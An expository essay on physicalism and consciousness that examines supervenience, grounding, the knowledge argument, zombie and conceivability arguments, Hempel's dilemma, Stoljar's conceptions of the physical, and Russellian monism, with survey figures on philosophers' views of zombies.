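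Grounding entails supervenience if grounds necessitate what they ground, but philosophers disagree about whether they do. Supervenience does not entail grounding. Since 7 is prime in every possible world, no two worlds that match physically can differ about it, so this fact supervenes on the physical facts. It supervenes on any other set of facts for the same reason, so its supervenience on the physical facts does not show that 7 is prime in virtue of them. Grounding physicalists can avoid having to ground arithmetic in physical facts by restricting their claim to concrete things, including minds.

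Many physicalists have favored one of the weaker versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they insist that everything in the world is "either physical or supervene[s] on the physical". D3 omits the second option, supervenience.

Robert Howell, in *Emergentism and supervenience physicalism* (2009), and Alex Moran, in *Grounding physicalism and the knowledge argument* (2023), also recognise a broader sense of "physical" that covers the narrowly physical facts and whatever depends on them in the right way. D3 is true in this sense on every version of physicalism, but only because "physical" now means roughly "acceptable to a physicalist".

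### Ghosts and blockers

John Hawthorne found a problem with Jackson's "nothing extra" clause, which excludes worlds with added ghosts. In his example, a certain brain state always comes with pain unless a non-physical "blocker" is present, and our world happens to contain no blockers. Physical duplicates of our world without additions contain no blockers either, so they all contain our pains, and our world passes Jackson's test. But a blocker could have prevented the pain without changing the brain state, and physicalists want a tighter connection between the two.

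Howell therefore proposes that physicalism is true of our world if and only if every physical duplicate of it is a complete duplicate of it or contains one. A world with an added ghost still contains a complete duplicate of ours, but a world with blockers does not, because some of our pains are missing. Howell accepts the odd consequence that physicalism could be true here even if rocks think in some other world with the same physics. He holds that physicalism has to guarantee only that "nothing in our world is weird".

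### Can both halves of the dilemma be true?

Non-reductive physicalists, who accept supervenience without reduction, often defend their view by arguing that very different creatures could share a mental state. If an octopus and a human can both be in pain without sharing any relevant brain state, then being in pain is not the same as being in any particular brain state.

This argument does not establish an irreducible phenomenal fact, because such a fact must be unexplained as well as distinct. Many different physiological systems could digest food, but *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2003) points out that physiology can still explain how any particular one does it. For physicalism to be true alongside irreducible phenomenal facts, the physical facts must necessitate the taste of Ann's lemon without fully explaining it. Whether this view counts as physicalism depends on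 whether necessitation is enough.

Jaegwon Kim, an early champion of supervenience, came to think that it was not enough for physicalism. Supervenience means that there is never a mental difference without a physical one. Emergentists can accept this, but they also believe that new mental properties, with causal powers of their own, appear when matter reaches a certain complexity, which is a kind of dualism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the same worry about defining physicalism by supervenience.

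Howell answers Kim by requiring metaphysical necessity. Traditional emergentists think the laws connecting brains with experiences could have been different, so their view does not meet this requirement.

Jessica Wilson's version of the objection is harder to answer because some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been different. An emergentist who agrees can say that every possible world with our physics also has our experiences. Howell replies that this emergentist must choose between two unwelcome views. If basic physical properties produce experience by their very nature, they already contain the seeds of mentality and are not really physical. If they do not, the laws of emergence are not necessary after all.

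Howell's reply works best if laws are necessary because of the nature of the properties they connect, but a dualist might find the necessity elsewhere. Moran gives the example of G. E. Moore's ethics, on which goodness is not a natural property, yet two things alike in every natural respect must be equally good. To show that such a view is coherent, Moran suggests imagining that God guarantees the connection. A dualist could say the same about experience. If God exists in every possible world and necessarily gives each kind of brain its experiences, then experience supervenes on the physical, even though it is something entirely different. Few philosophers believe this, but a definition of physicalism should not count those who do as physicalists, so physicalism probably requires more than necessitation.

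### What grounding adds

Most physicalists accept Jackson's premise that Mary knows all the physical facts while she is in her room, and deny that she learns a new coarse fact when she leaves. Moran rejects the premise and thinks that she does learn a new coarse fact, a part of reality that she had not known in any form. On his view, basic physical facts ground this new fact, so it is physical in the broad sense. Mary therefore did not know all the physical facts before she left, even if her lessons included all of basic physics.

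Even if supervening on physical facts does not make a fact physical, Moran argues that being grounded in them does, because a grounded fact in some sense *consists in* its grounds. The grounds also explain it, much as the motion of a radiator's molecules explains why the radiator is hot. Chemical and biological facts seem to count as physical because basic physical facts ground them, and he thinks phenomenal facts should count as physical for the same reason.

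The theological dualist's view does not meet these conditions, because it holds that God explains why a brain has the experience it does. Grounding physicalism requires the physical facts to provide the whole explanation. Grounding therefore adds an explanatory requirement to bare necessitation.

If physical facts fully explain the taste of a lemon by grounding it, then facts about that taste are not irreducible, which makes it harder to defend the claim that both halves of the dilemma are true. A grounding physicalist could answer that a ground can explain a fact without making it intelligible to anyone. The Blog of the APA's *comment on grounding physicalism and the explanatory gap* (2018) agrees that grounding cannot close the explanatory gap, even if it provides a "metaphysical explanation". So a grounding physicalist can call experience irreducible if "explain" means "make intelligible",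 but not if grounding counts as a full explanation.

It is also unclear how far this view differs from dualism. Moran thinks that metaphysical laws determine which physical facts ground which experiences, and he doubts that anyone could deduce these laws from the physical facts. Dualists also believe in laws that connect brains with experiences. A grounding physicalist can say that grounding laws, unlike the dualists' laws, could not have been different. But Moran also allows physicalists to deny that physical facts necessitate the experiences they ground. Physicalists who deny this give up supervenience. They then differ from dualists only in claiming that experiences hold *in virtue of* physical facts and are not merely produced by them, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that claim.

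### Would a perfect reasoner need to be told about water?

D2 would be safe, at least as a claim about deduction, if a perfect reasoner could deduce everything that the physical facts necessitate. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue that physicalism about experience is false if the microphysical truths do not entail the phenomenal truths a priori (by reasoning alone). They disagreed about whether the entailment holds, and the paper leaves that question open.

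Their main example is water. Nobody could discover by reasoning alone that water is H2O. But Chalmers and Jackson think that we could, in principle, know by reasoning alone that *if* the world is a certain way in every detail, then water is H2O. They divide the details into four parts:

- P contains every microphysical truth, including the laws of physics.
- Q contains every phenomenal truth, so it covers what it is like to be each subject at each time.
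- T adds that this is all there is, which excludes extras such as angels.
- I is a "you are here" marker, which tells the reasoner who she is and what time it is.

Imagine a woman who has the concept of water but has set aside everything she learned from experience. From P, she works out that H2O molecules lie in the hollows of a certain planet, evaporate and fall back as drops. Adding Q, she works out that this stuff looks clear to people and that they feel less thirsty after drinking it. From I, she learns that she lives on that planet, and not on a distant one where a different substance, XYZ, behaves and looks the same. She can now conclude that water is H2O. If the description had put XYZ around her instead, she would have concluded that water is XYZ. The "if" part of the conditional contains all the evidence she uses, so she needs no further evidence to know that the whole conditional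 is true.

Chalmers and Jackson were replying to a 1999 paper by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who denied that there are such entailments even for water and life. Block and Stalnaker argue, among other things, that nobody can define "water" or "life" in a way that would support the deduction. Chalmers and Jackson reply that deductions don't require definitions. In their example, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people can see that Smith's belief is true but is not knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define "knowledge" without success.

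Block and Stalnaker also imagine someone who does not know that water consists of molecules. If we gave her a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water, she could not deduce that the H2O is boiling, because for all she knows the liquid around her is XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but point out that she lacks information about her location, which the indexical information they call "I" would provide.

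In another of Block and Stalnaker's examples, the physics is normal, but a non-physical "ghost heat" plays the same causal role as molecular motion. There would then be two kinds of heat, so P alone does not imply that all heat is molecular motion. The natural reply is that T excludes ghost heat along with the angels.

Jonathan Schaffer's objection, which Moran uses, is more difficult. Suppose that two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are bonded in the usual way. Some philosophers, called nihilists, think that only the three atoms exist and that they do not compose a molecule. The nihilists may be wrong, but their view is consistent, and Schaffer argues that even an ideal reasoner could not rule it out a priori. If so, not even chemistry follows from physics by reasoning alone, and it would be unfair to demand this of experience. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* contains a related argument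 that people would need principles linking the microphysical and everyday levels to make these deductions, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for such principles without making their position trivial.

These objections make it doubtful that everything else follows from physics a priori. But the gap in Schaffer's example seems smaller than the one in Mary's case. Someone who knows all about the three atoms but still wonders whether they compose a fourth thing is not missing anything comparable to knowing what red looks like.

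Even if Chalmers and Jackson are right about water, their example does not establish that a physicalist must be able to deduce truths about experience from physical truths. They had to include the phenomenal truths, Q, among their premises because we recognise water partly by how it looks and tastes. Their argument suggests that if we cannot deduce phenomenal truths from physical ones, then experience is a special case, along with whatever we identify by means of it. A physicalist can accept this and try to explain why. Moran observes that anyone who knows what a party is can tell that one is going on if they know that people are revelling together. He doubts that an experience could be defined in physical terms in a similar way. If he is right, this may explain why the deduction fails, but a dualist would also expect there to be no such definition.

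### The zombie argument

If experience is the exception, perhaps it could have been missing altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, few people, if any, think that zombies actually exist. The question is whether they could have existed. Let P again be the complete microphysical truth about our world, and let Q now be some truth about somebody's experience. Chalmers argues as follows:

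1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

For the first premise, it is enough to conceive of a physical duplicate of you to whom coffee tastes slightly different; the duplicate need not be a complete zombie. Supporters say they find no contradiction in such a description, however carefully they think about it. Dennett replies that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate how much they have to imagine. Others expect some future discovery to make zombies inconceivable. Chalmers doubts that any discovery in physics could do this, because he thinks new physics would only tell us more about structure and dynamics.

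The third premise is a version of D3 that most physicalists accept. It allows non-physical facts, as long as every possible world with our physics includes them. Someone who avoids the original dilemma by claiming supervenience instead of identity therefore still has to answer the zombie argument. Grounding physicalists who deny that grounds necessitate can reject the third premise, but other physicalists have to reject one of the first two.

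### Kripke and the two ways of considering a world

Saul Kripke's work gives physicalists a reason to doubt that everything conceivable is possible. He argued that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. A world with a different chemical, XYZ, in its rivers would contain something like water, but not water. "Water is H2O" is therefore a necessary truth, even though people could discover it only by observation. It is conceivable that water is not H2O, in the sense that reasoning alone does not rule it out, but it is not possible. The physicalists Chalmers calls "type-B materialists" say that zombies are likewise conceivable but impossible.

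Kripke did not think the comparison worked. Joseph Levine explains why in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*. When we seem to imagine water that is not H2O, we are imagining something else that superficially behaves like water. But we cannot similarly explain away the apparent possibility of pain without its supposed brain state, because to imagine a state that feels like pain is to imagine pain.

Chalmers develops this into a more general argument, using what he calls two-dimensional semantics. In one possible world, the watery stuff is XYZ. If our own world turns out to be like that, then water is XYZ, and "Water is not H2O" is true. But if our water is H2O, as chemists tell us, and the XYZ world is merely a way things could have been, then "Water is not H2O" is false of that world, because XYZ is not water. In Chalmers's terms, the XYZ world *verifies* the sentence but does not *satisfy*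 it.

With this distinction, he argues against type-B materialism in these steps:

1. If reasoning alone cannot rule out a statement, some possible world verifies it.
2. Reasoning alone cannot rule out that P is true and Q is false, so some world verifies this.
3. That world also *satisfies* the claim that Q is false. Something can seem like water without being water, but whatever feels conscious is conscious.
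4. If the world also satisfies P, it has all our physics without all our experiences, and physicalism is false.
5. If it verifies P without satisfying it, then it has the same physical structure as our world, but whatever has that structure is different in its intrinsic nature. Experience in our world then depends on that nature.

Step 5 describes type-F monism, the view that physics describes what matter does but leaves open what matter is in itself. Chalmers considers this view much more radical than ordinary type-B materialism. He concludes that either materialism is false or type-F monism is true.

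A type-B materialist can best resist the argument by denying that step 1 applies to experience. Chalmers thinks this is ad hoc. In the rest of science, he says, we treat a connection we cannot derive from anything more basic as a fundamental law, and fundamental laws connect distinct things. In his view, type-B materialists find such a connection between brains and experiences, but call it an identity or a necessity to keep their materialism.

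Chalmers has described a real drawback, but step 1 rests largely on examples such as water and heat. If he and Jackson are right about those examples, we can deduce the necessary truth in each case from a complete description of the world. Type-B materialists already think experience is different in this respect, so they have some reason to expect it to be an exception to step 1. There may be other exceptions. In a note, Chalmers and Jackson mention the view that God exists necessarily but that nobody could know this a priori. On that view, reasoning alone cannot rule out a world without God, but no such world is possible. The view may be false, but it would be surprising if a principle about the meaning of sentences were enough to refute it.

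Physicalists can also use the step from conceivability to possibility against dualism. Richard Brown describes "shombies", which are physical duplicates of us that have experiences like ours without anything non-physical. If shombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then experience could be purely physical. A dualist who relies on zombies therefore has to deny that shombies are conceivable.

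Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, argues separately against physicalism from a similar denial, that we can conceive of physical truths grounding phenomenal truths. He takes inconceivability to be a guide to falsity. He thinks that anyone who reasonably accepts the zombie argument has to accept this one too, but not vice versa. His argument also threatens physicalists who avoid the zombie argument by holding that physical truths ground phenomenal truths without necessitating them. But Nagel's pre-Socratic philosopher could not conceive of matter being energy, even though it is, so Cutter needs to show that better concepts would not make the grounding conceivable to us.

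### What philosophers think about zombies

The survey in Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. The respondents to its question about zombies divided almost exactly as those in the 2009 survey had:

| Zombies are... | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36% | 37% |
| metaphysically possible | 23% | 24% |
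| inconceivable | 16% | 16% |
| other answers | 25% | 23% |

These figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. As *PhilPapers Survey 2020* explains, respondents could also say, for example, that the question was too unclear to answer or that there was no fact of the matter.

The most popular answer is the type-B materialist's. More than twice as many respondents chose it as said that zombies are inconceivable. This suggests that many physicalists believe the physical facts necessitate experience but do not think anyone could establish this by reasoning alone. Fewer respondents thought zombies possible (24%) than favoured non-physicalism about the mind, so some opponents of physicalism probably have reasons that do not depend on zombies.

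### D3 for supervenience physicalists

A supervenience physicalist would reject D3 as it stands, but accept this version:

- D3*. If some positive fact could have failed to hold while every physical fact still held, physicalism is false.

The word "positive" excludes negative facts, such as the fact that there are no angels. Arithmetical facts are not a problem, because they are necessary; 7, for example, could not have failed to be prime. Someone who thinks that physicalism also requires grounding can accept D3* and add that requirement, provided that grounds necessitate what they ground.

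With D3* in place of D3, the argument against physicalism is no longer valid. D2 and D4 imply only that some fact is not physical. To conclude that physicalism is false, D3* also requires that this fact could have been missing from a world with all our physical facts. The zombie argument is meant to show that it could have been.

A critic could instead keep D3 and use "physical" in the broad sense throughout, so that it includes whatever the narrowly physical facts necessitate. D3 is then true on supervenience physicalism, but D2 becomes a much stronger claim. It now implies that if the narrowly physical facts necessitate every fact about experience, then a third-person description can be complete. Type-B materialists deny this implication if a complete description is one from which a perfect reasoner could deduce everything about experience.

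The dilemma therefore does not force supervenience physicalists to give up irreducible phenomenal facts. But if they accept D4 as a claim about deduction, they must believe that the physical facts necessitate some facts about experience that no reasoner could deduce from a third-person description. List's argument would rule out even this position, because he thinks first-person facts do not supervene on third-person facts at all.

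## What counts as physical

D1, D2 and D3 all contain the word "physical", and nothing in the argument explains what it means. Defining the narrowly physical facts as the basic facts of a completed physics only postpones the question, because nobody has a completed physics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar points out that Thales would have faced the same demand for an explanation, because we can't understand the claim that everything is water without some idea of what water is.

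### Hempel's dilemma

Physicalists naturally want to say that the physical is whatever physicists describe. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked which physics they have in mind. Eighteenth-century physicists believed in caloric fluid, a substance that supposedly made things hot, and there is no such thing. Today's physicists will presumably have to revise their theories too. Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets out the resulting argument roughly as follows:

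1. If physical properties are by definition those in present physical theory, physicalism is false.
2. If physical properties are by definition those in an ideal, finished physical theory, we do not know what physicalism says.
3. Physical properties are by definition either those in present theory or those in an ideal one.
4. Therefore, either physicalism is false or we do not know what it says.

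Present physics is almost certainly incomplete, and Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, adds that its two main parts, quantum mechanics and relativity theory, are inconsistent with each other. Suppose physicists later discover a fundamental property that nothing in present physics necessitates, and that has no more to do with minds than mass does. If "physical" means "included in present physical theory", this property is not physical, and its existence makes physicalism false.

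Stoljar objects to the other definition, on which the physical is whatever a finished physics describes. He imagines that scientists complete their theory in 3027 and that it includes properties F, G and H. Physicalism would then be the claim that these properties necessitate everything else, but we have no idea what F, G and H stand for. Mørch adds that a finished physics might even include immortal souls alongside quarks and electrons. If so, souls would count as physical, and physicalism would exclude nothing.

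Both definitions undermine the dilemma about experience. If "physical" means "in present theory", physicalism is already false, and an irreducible phenomenal fact would just be one more counterexample. If it means "in the finished theory", D2 loses its support, because a finished physics that included experiences might use terms that people could understand only by having those experiences.

Some physicalists, including J. J. C. Smart and Lewis, reply that present physics is complete, at least in the respects that matter. Stoljar sees no practical way to settle this. Pessimists can point out that humans are evolved creatures in a very small part of the universe, and optimists can answer that this does not prove that anything is missing. Mørch mentions another reply, that the physical is whatever a finished physics describes, provided that physics is continuous with ours. This seems to exclude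 the right things, such as souls, which would be too sharp a break, but it is vague about how much continuity is enough. Stoljar similarly objects that defining a property as physical if it is "sufficiently similar" to those in present theory leaves open in what respects it must be similar.

Alyssa Ney suggests that physicalism is the attitude of believing in exactly the things that exist according to physics, rather than a claim. Stoljar objects that Democritus was a materialist long before there was any physics to follow. And if future physicists had to add irreducible minds to their theory, people with Ney's attitude would believe in them, which hardly seems physicalist. D3 would also make no sense on her view, because an attitude can't be false.

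Stoljar himself rejects the third premise of Hempel's argument. Medieval physicists thought that someone who throws a stone gives it "impetus", which keeps it moving until air and gravity wear the impetus away. Nothing has impetus, so neither present physics nor an ideal one will include it. Yet impetus is surely a physical property, and a world that worked as the medieval theory describes could be a purely physical world. So "physical" can't mean "in present theory", "in the ideal theory", or "in" any other particular theory. At best, it means "in a theory of the physical *kind*". Stoljar suspects that people accept the third premise because they confuse it with the logical truth that a theory is either current or not. But many theories, such as impetus physics, are neither current nor ideal.

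This seems to dispose of Hempel's argument. It does not tell us what kind of theory a physical theory is, as Stoljar admits.

Perhaps we could restate the dilemma by replacing "physical" with "non-phenomenal" throughout. Stoljar notes that the knowledge argument, if it works, shows that phenomenal facts do not follow from *any* non-phenomenal facts, physical or not. In the restated dilemma, D2 would be the claim that if non-phenomenal facts settle everything about experience, experience has a complete third-person description. But that needs a new assumption, that people can understand every non-phenomenal fact from a third-person description, and it is not obvious why this should be so.

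### Defining the physical by what it is not

A more direct way to keep souls out of a finished physics is to exclude them by definition. On the simplest negative definition, a property is physical if and only if it is not mental. Stoljar's counterexample is *élan vital*, the life force of the vitalists, which would be neither mental nor physical. The definition also conflicts with identity theory. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, it is both mental and physical, and so by this definition both mental and not mental.

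Jessica Wilson's version excludes only what is *fundamentally* mental, and this is one of her conditions for being physical. Nerve fibres can then be physical even if their firing is pain. Mørch combines this condition with the appeal to physics. She defines physicalism as the view that a finished physics, roughly continuous with ours, can fully describe the fundamental constituents of reality without treating consciousness or anything like it as fundamental.

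Howell's version, which he used against Wilson's objection to supervenience physicalism, excludes basic properties that contain the seeds of mentality. This negative condition fits the "rigorous separation between epistemological and metaphysical issues" he insists on in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism* (2009), because it concerns only what the basic parts of the world are like, not what anyone can say or learn about them. On this view, D3 is secure in the most important case, because fundamental experiences would refute physicalism. But D2 has no support, because we can't infer whether a textbook could convey a property from the fact that the property is not fundamentally mental.

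The negative definition depends on the meaning of "mental", and Dove and Elpidorou (2020), in *A Dilemma about the Mental*, argue that this word is as hard to define as "physical". They retell a story about Herbert Feigl, who admitted in a lecture that science had not yet explained qualia. Carnap interrupted to say that science was beginning to explain them by means of the alpha factor. Feigl asked what the alpha factor was, and Carnap offered to tell him as soon as Feigl said what qualia were.

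Philosophers have since given many answers to Carnap's question. Some say qualia are intrinsic properties of experiences, some that they are ways experiences represent the world, and some that they don't exist. Dove and Elpidorou conclude that our present conception of the mental is probably mistaken in important ways. If the negative condition uses that conception, it is trivially true, since nothing fundamental will fit a mistaken conception. If it uses the conception in some future theory of mind, it is empty, since we don't know what that conception will be.

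One could answer that we don't need a theory of the mental, because we can pick it out by attending to a pain and thinking "that". Dove and Elpidorou accept this as a starting point, but deny that it can settle metaphysical questions. They seem half right, because it is enough for some cases but not others. A cook with false beliefs about the chemistry of salt can still leave it out of the soup, just as a physicalist with false beliefs about pain can still deny that electrons feel it. But the cook may not know whether an unlabelled white powder is salt. Similarly, the negative condition is clear enough when applied to souls and pains, but not when applied to properties that make up experiences yet are unlike any experience we know.

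### Stoljar's two conceptions

Stoljar thinks that philosophers have two ideas of a physical property:

- On the **theory-based conception**, it is the sort of property that physical theory describes.
- On the **object-based conception**, it is the sort of property that ordinary physical objects, such as rocks and planets, and their constituents have.

The theory-based and object-based conceptions would count the same properties as physical if physical theory described everything about rocks. But many philosophers think that it describes only dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. A ball is disposed to roll when someone pushes it because it is round. An electron is disposed to repel other electrons, and perhaps it too has some further property that explains why. Philosophers call such a property "categorical". If physical theory leaves out the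 electron's categorical property, that property is not physical on the theory-based conception, but it is physical on the object-based conception because rocks contain electrons.

On the theory-based conception, D2 looks plausible. People can learn physical theories from textbooks, so if the theories cover every fact, a third-person description of experience should be possible. Type-B materialists will still doubt that anyone could deduce the facts about experience from that description. D3 is the weaker premise. In *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism*, Stoljar imagines a world that contains only one solid atom. Suppose something about the atom, which he calls "Stuff", makes it solid. A description of the atom's solidity, size, shape and position would leave Stuff out. Yet if materialism is true anywhere, it is surely true in that world. So physicalism can be true even if physical theory omits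 some facts.

The object-based conception reverses this. If experience is something over and above the whole nature of the matter in rocks, planets and brains, physicalism seems false, so D3 is plausible. But matter may have properties that no textbook could convey. If it does, D2 fails.

The argument against physicalism need not use "physical" in one sense in D2 and another in D3, because some physicalists don't accept the object-based conception. Lewtas (2014) argues in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* that physicalists take their picture of the world from science because science has been so successful, and that they lose this justification if they add things that no scientist could detect. Physicalists of this kind can't believe in Stuff. For them, any fact that physical theory neither states nor necessitates refutes physicalism, so D2 and D3 are plausible together.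 The same is true for anyone who adopts Mørch's combined definition. Only physicalists who think that matter has a nature beyond what physical theory describes can defend themselves by charging the argument with equivocation, and they have to believe in this nature without experimental evidence.

The object-based conception seems to give the wrong result if all the rocks and planets around us turn out to be conscious beings like ourselves. Their consciousness would count as physical because it would be a property of ordinary physical objects. Stoljar replies that this problem affects any definition by examples. Someone who explained "red" as the colour of blood would face the same problem if blood turned out to be green, but we don't conclude that nobody understands the word "red".

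### Are we missing some physical facts?

Stoljar originally used his distinction to solve a puzzle. A blog post, *explaining supervenience* (2006), reproduces the abstract of his paper *Two Conceptions of the Physical*, which gives four claims that can't all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, then a priori physicalism is true (someone could deduce all the facts from the physical ones).
2. A priori physicalism is false.
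3. If physicalism is false, epiphenomenalism is true (experiences have no physical effects).
4. Epiphenomenalism is false.

Stoljar thinks that on the theory-based conception (2) is plausibly true and (3) false, and that on the object-based conception the reverse is so. To see why, suppose that experience depends on the categorical properties of matter. Then nobody could deduce experience from physical theory, but it could have effects, because those properties underlie everything that matter does. Someone who knew both physical theory and the categorical properties might be able to deduce everything.

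Stoljar thinks consciousness seems so puzzling because we are unaware of some non-experiential facts that make up experience. *Ignorance and Imagination*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his story about slugs who live on a mosaic. The slugs come to believe both that the facts about circles depend on facts about other shapes and that they do not. They don't know that the circles are made up of tiles shaped like slices of pie. If they did, the puzzle would disappear.

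He uses the same idea against the zombie argument. Suppose we know that a box contains citrus fruit, but not what else is in it. Someone claims to conceive of a box that is identical in every respect but contains no apples. This person has conceived only of a box with citrus fruit and no apples. It is identical to our box only if ours has no apples either, which we don't know. Similarly, someone who claims to conceive of my physical duplicate tasting more bitterness in his coffee has conceived only of a person who matches me in the physical respects we know about.

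Stoljar's suggestion challenges either D4 or D2, depending on what the missing facts are like. If a future textbook could state them, D2 may be true, but Mary's present ignorance gives us no reason to believe D4. If no textbook could ever convey them, D4 may be true, but D2 is false. The argument against physicalism fails in both cases, so Stoljar does not have to say which kind of facts they are.

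Hohwy (2005), in *Explanation and Two Conceptions of the Physical*, doubts that this sort of physicalism would really explain experience. Stoljar might accept that. Closer To Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism* reports his view that we may never have a complete theory of the world, and that his hypothesis explains consciousness only in an abstract sense, by implying that it depends on something else. An explanation this abstract is enough to block an argument against physicalism, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to become a physicalist.

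### Is all physical information structural?

Torin Alter and Chalmers think we know enough about physics to rule out relevant surprises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are among the philosophers who define a physical theory by its restricted vocabulary. Russell's strict version of 1927 allows only the vocabulary of logic and mathematics, while present-day versions add words for causes and laws. On this proposal, physical information is structural information. This would answer Hempel's dilemma, because even if physicists replace every theory they now hold, we already know what kind of thing "physical" refers to as long as the new theories use only this vocabulary.

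We can write a structural description by replacing a theory's special terms with variables. "Things with negative charge repel one another" becomes "There is some property such that things with it repel one another". Rewriting the whole theory this way gives a description of the roles that certain properties play, but not of what those properties are in themselves. Chalmers lets the description keep terms for space, time, laws, logic and mathematics.

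The proposal gives D2 better support than anything else so far, since Mary could learn any description of this kind from black-and-white television. It also leads to an argument for D4, which is a more careful version of the one Tournesol gave in the forum debate:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics (the way structure changes).
2. Whatever we can deduce from descriptions of that kind is also about structure and dynamics.
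3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

If this is right, we can't expect future physics to help. Stoljar answers that the argument fails on every clear meaning of "structure". If it means mathematical structure, the first claim is false, because physics is about electrons and not only about numbers. If it means relations between things, the second claim is false, because we can deduce a region's shape from how the points that make it up are arranged in space, and a shape is not a relation to anything else.

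Derk Pereboom replies to the example of shape that a ball's roundness is only *relatively* intrinsic, because it consists in relations among the ball's parts. An *absolutely* intrinsic property would not consist in relations at any level, and nobody could deduce it from them. This repairs the second claim, but the third claim must now be that experience involves absolutely intrinsic properties. Stoljar thinks that neither theory nor introspection shows that it does.

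Stoljar has a separate objection to Chalmers's version, on which spatial words refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. If those causes count as physical, we don't yet know what they are like, so we can't rule out that consciousness consists in them. If a physical description is only a claim that there are *some* causes with certain effects, then physics can't describe what causes our experiences, which Stoljar finds incredible.

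Lewtas takes the opposite side. He argues that scientists can learn about things only through their effects on the senses and on instruments, so science reveals only relations and dispositions. He thinks experience has intrinsic properties that do not reduce to these, and that physicalism is therefore false. His argument requires experience to be intrinsic at every level, with no relations or dispositions underlying it. The way experience seems does not establish this. The redness of a sunset seems to be a matter of how the experience is here and now, whatever its causes and effects, but the roundness of a ball also seems to be a matter of how the ball is here and now.

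### Russellian monism

If physics describes only structure, we can still ask what has that structure. Russellian monism, which Chalmers also calls type-F monism, connects this question with the problem of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Russellian Monism* divides the view into three claims.

Physics describes the world in terms of its structure and dynamics. A physicist who specifies a particle's mass is, in effect, specifying how readily forces accelerate it, and one who specifies its charge is specifying how it attracts and repels other particles. Physicists describe each kind of particle by its effects on others, and they describe those others in the same way.

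Next, there are properties that underlie this structure, as a ball's roundness underlies its tendency to roll. Philosophers call them "quiddities". Some philosophers of science see no need for them and hold that the physical world is nothing but structure. Russellian monists find it hard to believe that relations could exist without anything that stands in them.

Finally, quiddities help to make up consciousness. They may be experiences themselves, or they may be properties that amount to experience only when combined in the right way. The physicist Arthur Eddington argued for the first idea in 1928. He said that physicists know atoms only from instrument readings, but that in the case of his own brain he also knew that consciousness lay behind the readings. He expected whatever lay behind other readings to be similar in nature, though not always with the special features of a conscious mind.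 He was generalizing from a single, unusual case, but nobody has another case to compare it with.

Russellian monists say that Mary's lessons covered the structure of colour vision but left out the quiddities. They say that people who think they can conceive of zombies are really conceiving of creatures with our structure but different quiddities, or none. On their view, quiddities underlie what matter does, so experiences can have effects without interfering with the laws of physics.

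Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, disputes the last of these advantages. If a different quiddity had underlain negative charge, electrons would still have behaved in the same way, so it seems to make no difference which quiddity they have. Howell concludes that even if experiences are causally relevant, it is not because of how they feel. Defenders reply that causes don't usually have to necessitate their effects. A brick can break a window even if something else could have broken it. That is a fair answer to the claim that quiddities do nothing, but it is less clear that it answers Howell's complaint that the painfulness of pain should matter to what pain does.

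### A third option?

Since D1 is a matter of logic, facts about quiddities are either physical or not. Which they are depends on the definition of "physical":

| Quiddities are... | Theory-based conception | Object-based conception | Negative definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| experiences (Russellian panpsychism) | not physical | physical | not physical |
| properties that are not experiences but can together make up experiences (Russellian panprotopsychism) | not physical | physical | physical, unless it also excludes "protomental" properties |

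Stoljar recommends the object-based answer, at least for quiddities like Stuff, because even an atom that existed alone would have one. Lewtas objects that physicalists have always defined themselves by denying that mentality is basic, and that they were arguing against views on which electrons have a conscious or almost conscious nature. Both are reasonable decisions about how to use the word "physical", and classifying a philosopher's view differently changes nothing about the world.

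Moving from one row to the other is different because it means taking another view of what exists. If quiddities are experiences, some fundamental facts are phenomenal, and nothing explains them in other terms. They are irreducible whether or not we also call them physical. If quiddities are not experiences and fully explain ours, there are no irreducible phenomenal facts. Amy Kind complains that Russellian monism leaves us "essentially back where we started" because it does not settle whether consciousness is fundamental. Alter and Sam Coleman reply that it was only meant to provide a better framework for asking that question. As far as the dilemma goes, Kind seems right, because a Russellian monist still has to make a choice that looks much like the one between dualism and physicalism.

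The panprotopsychist version is more promising because it might allow someone to accept D4 and remain a physicalist. But suppose Mary's lessons included all the truths about quiddities. It seems that she would still not know what red looks like, in which case adding quiddities to physics does not help the physicalist. Alter answers that some of these truths may be impossible to convey in the language of science. If he is right and we call quiddities physical, then D2 is false, because some physical facts have no complete third-person description.

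The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several candidates for physical quiddities, including the "prime matter" of the Aristotelians, solidity as Locke understood it, and causal powers that explain a thing's tendencies instead of consisting in them. Mary could apparently read about all of these in her room. The physicalist needs a property that is not an experience and that no lesson could teach. Nobody has described one, though perhaps nobody could, even if such properties exist.

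### Neutral monism and the problem of combination

Neutral monists hold that the basic elements of the world are neither mental nor physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism*, most of them believe that minds and material things exist but consist of groups of neutral elements. Some versions of Russellian monism take quiddities to be neutral in this sense.

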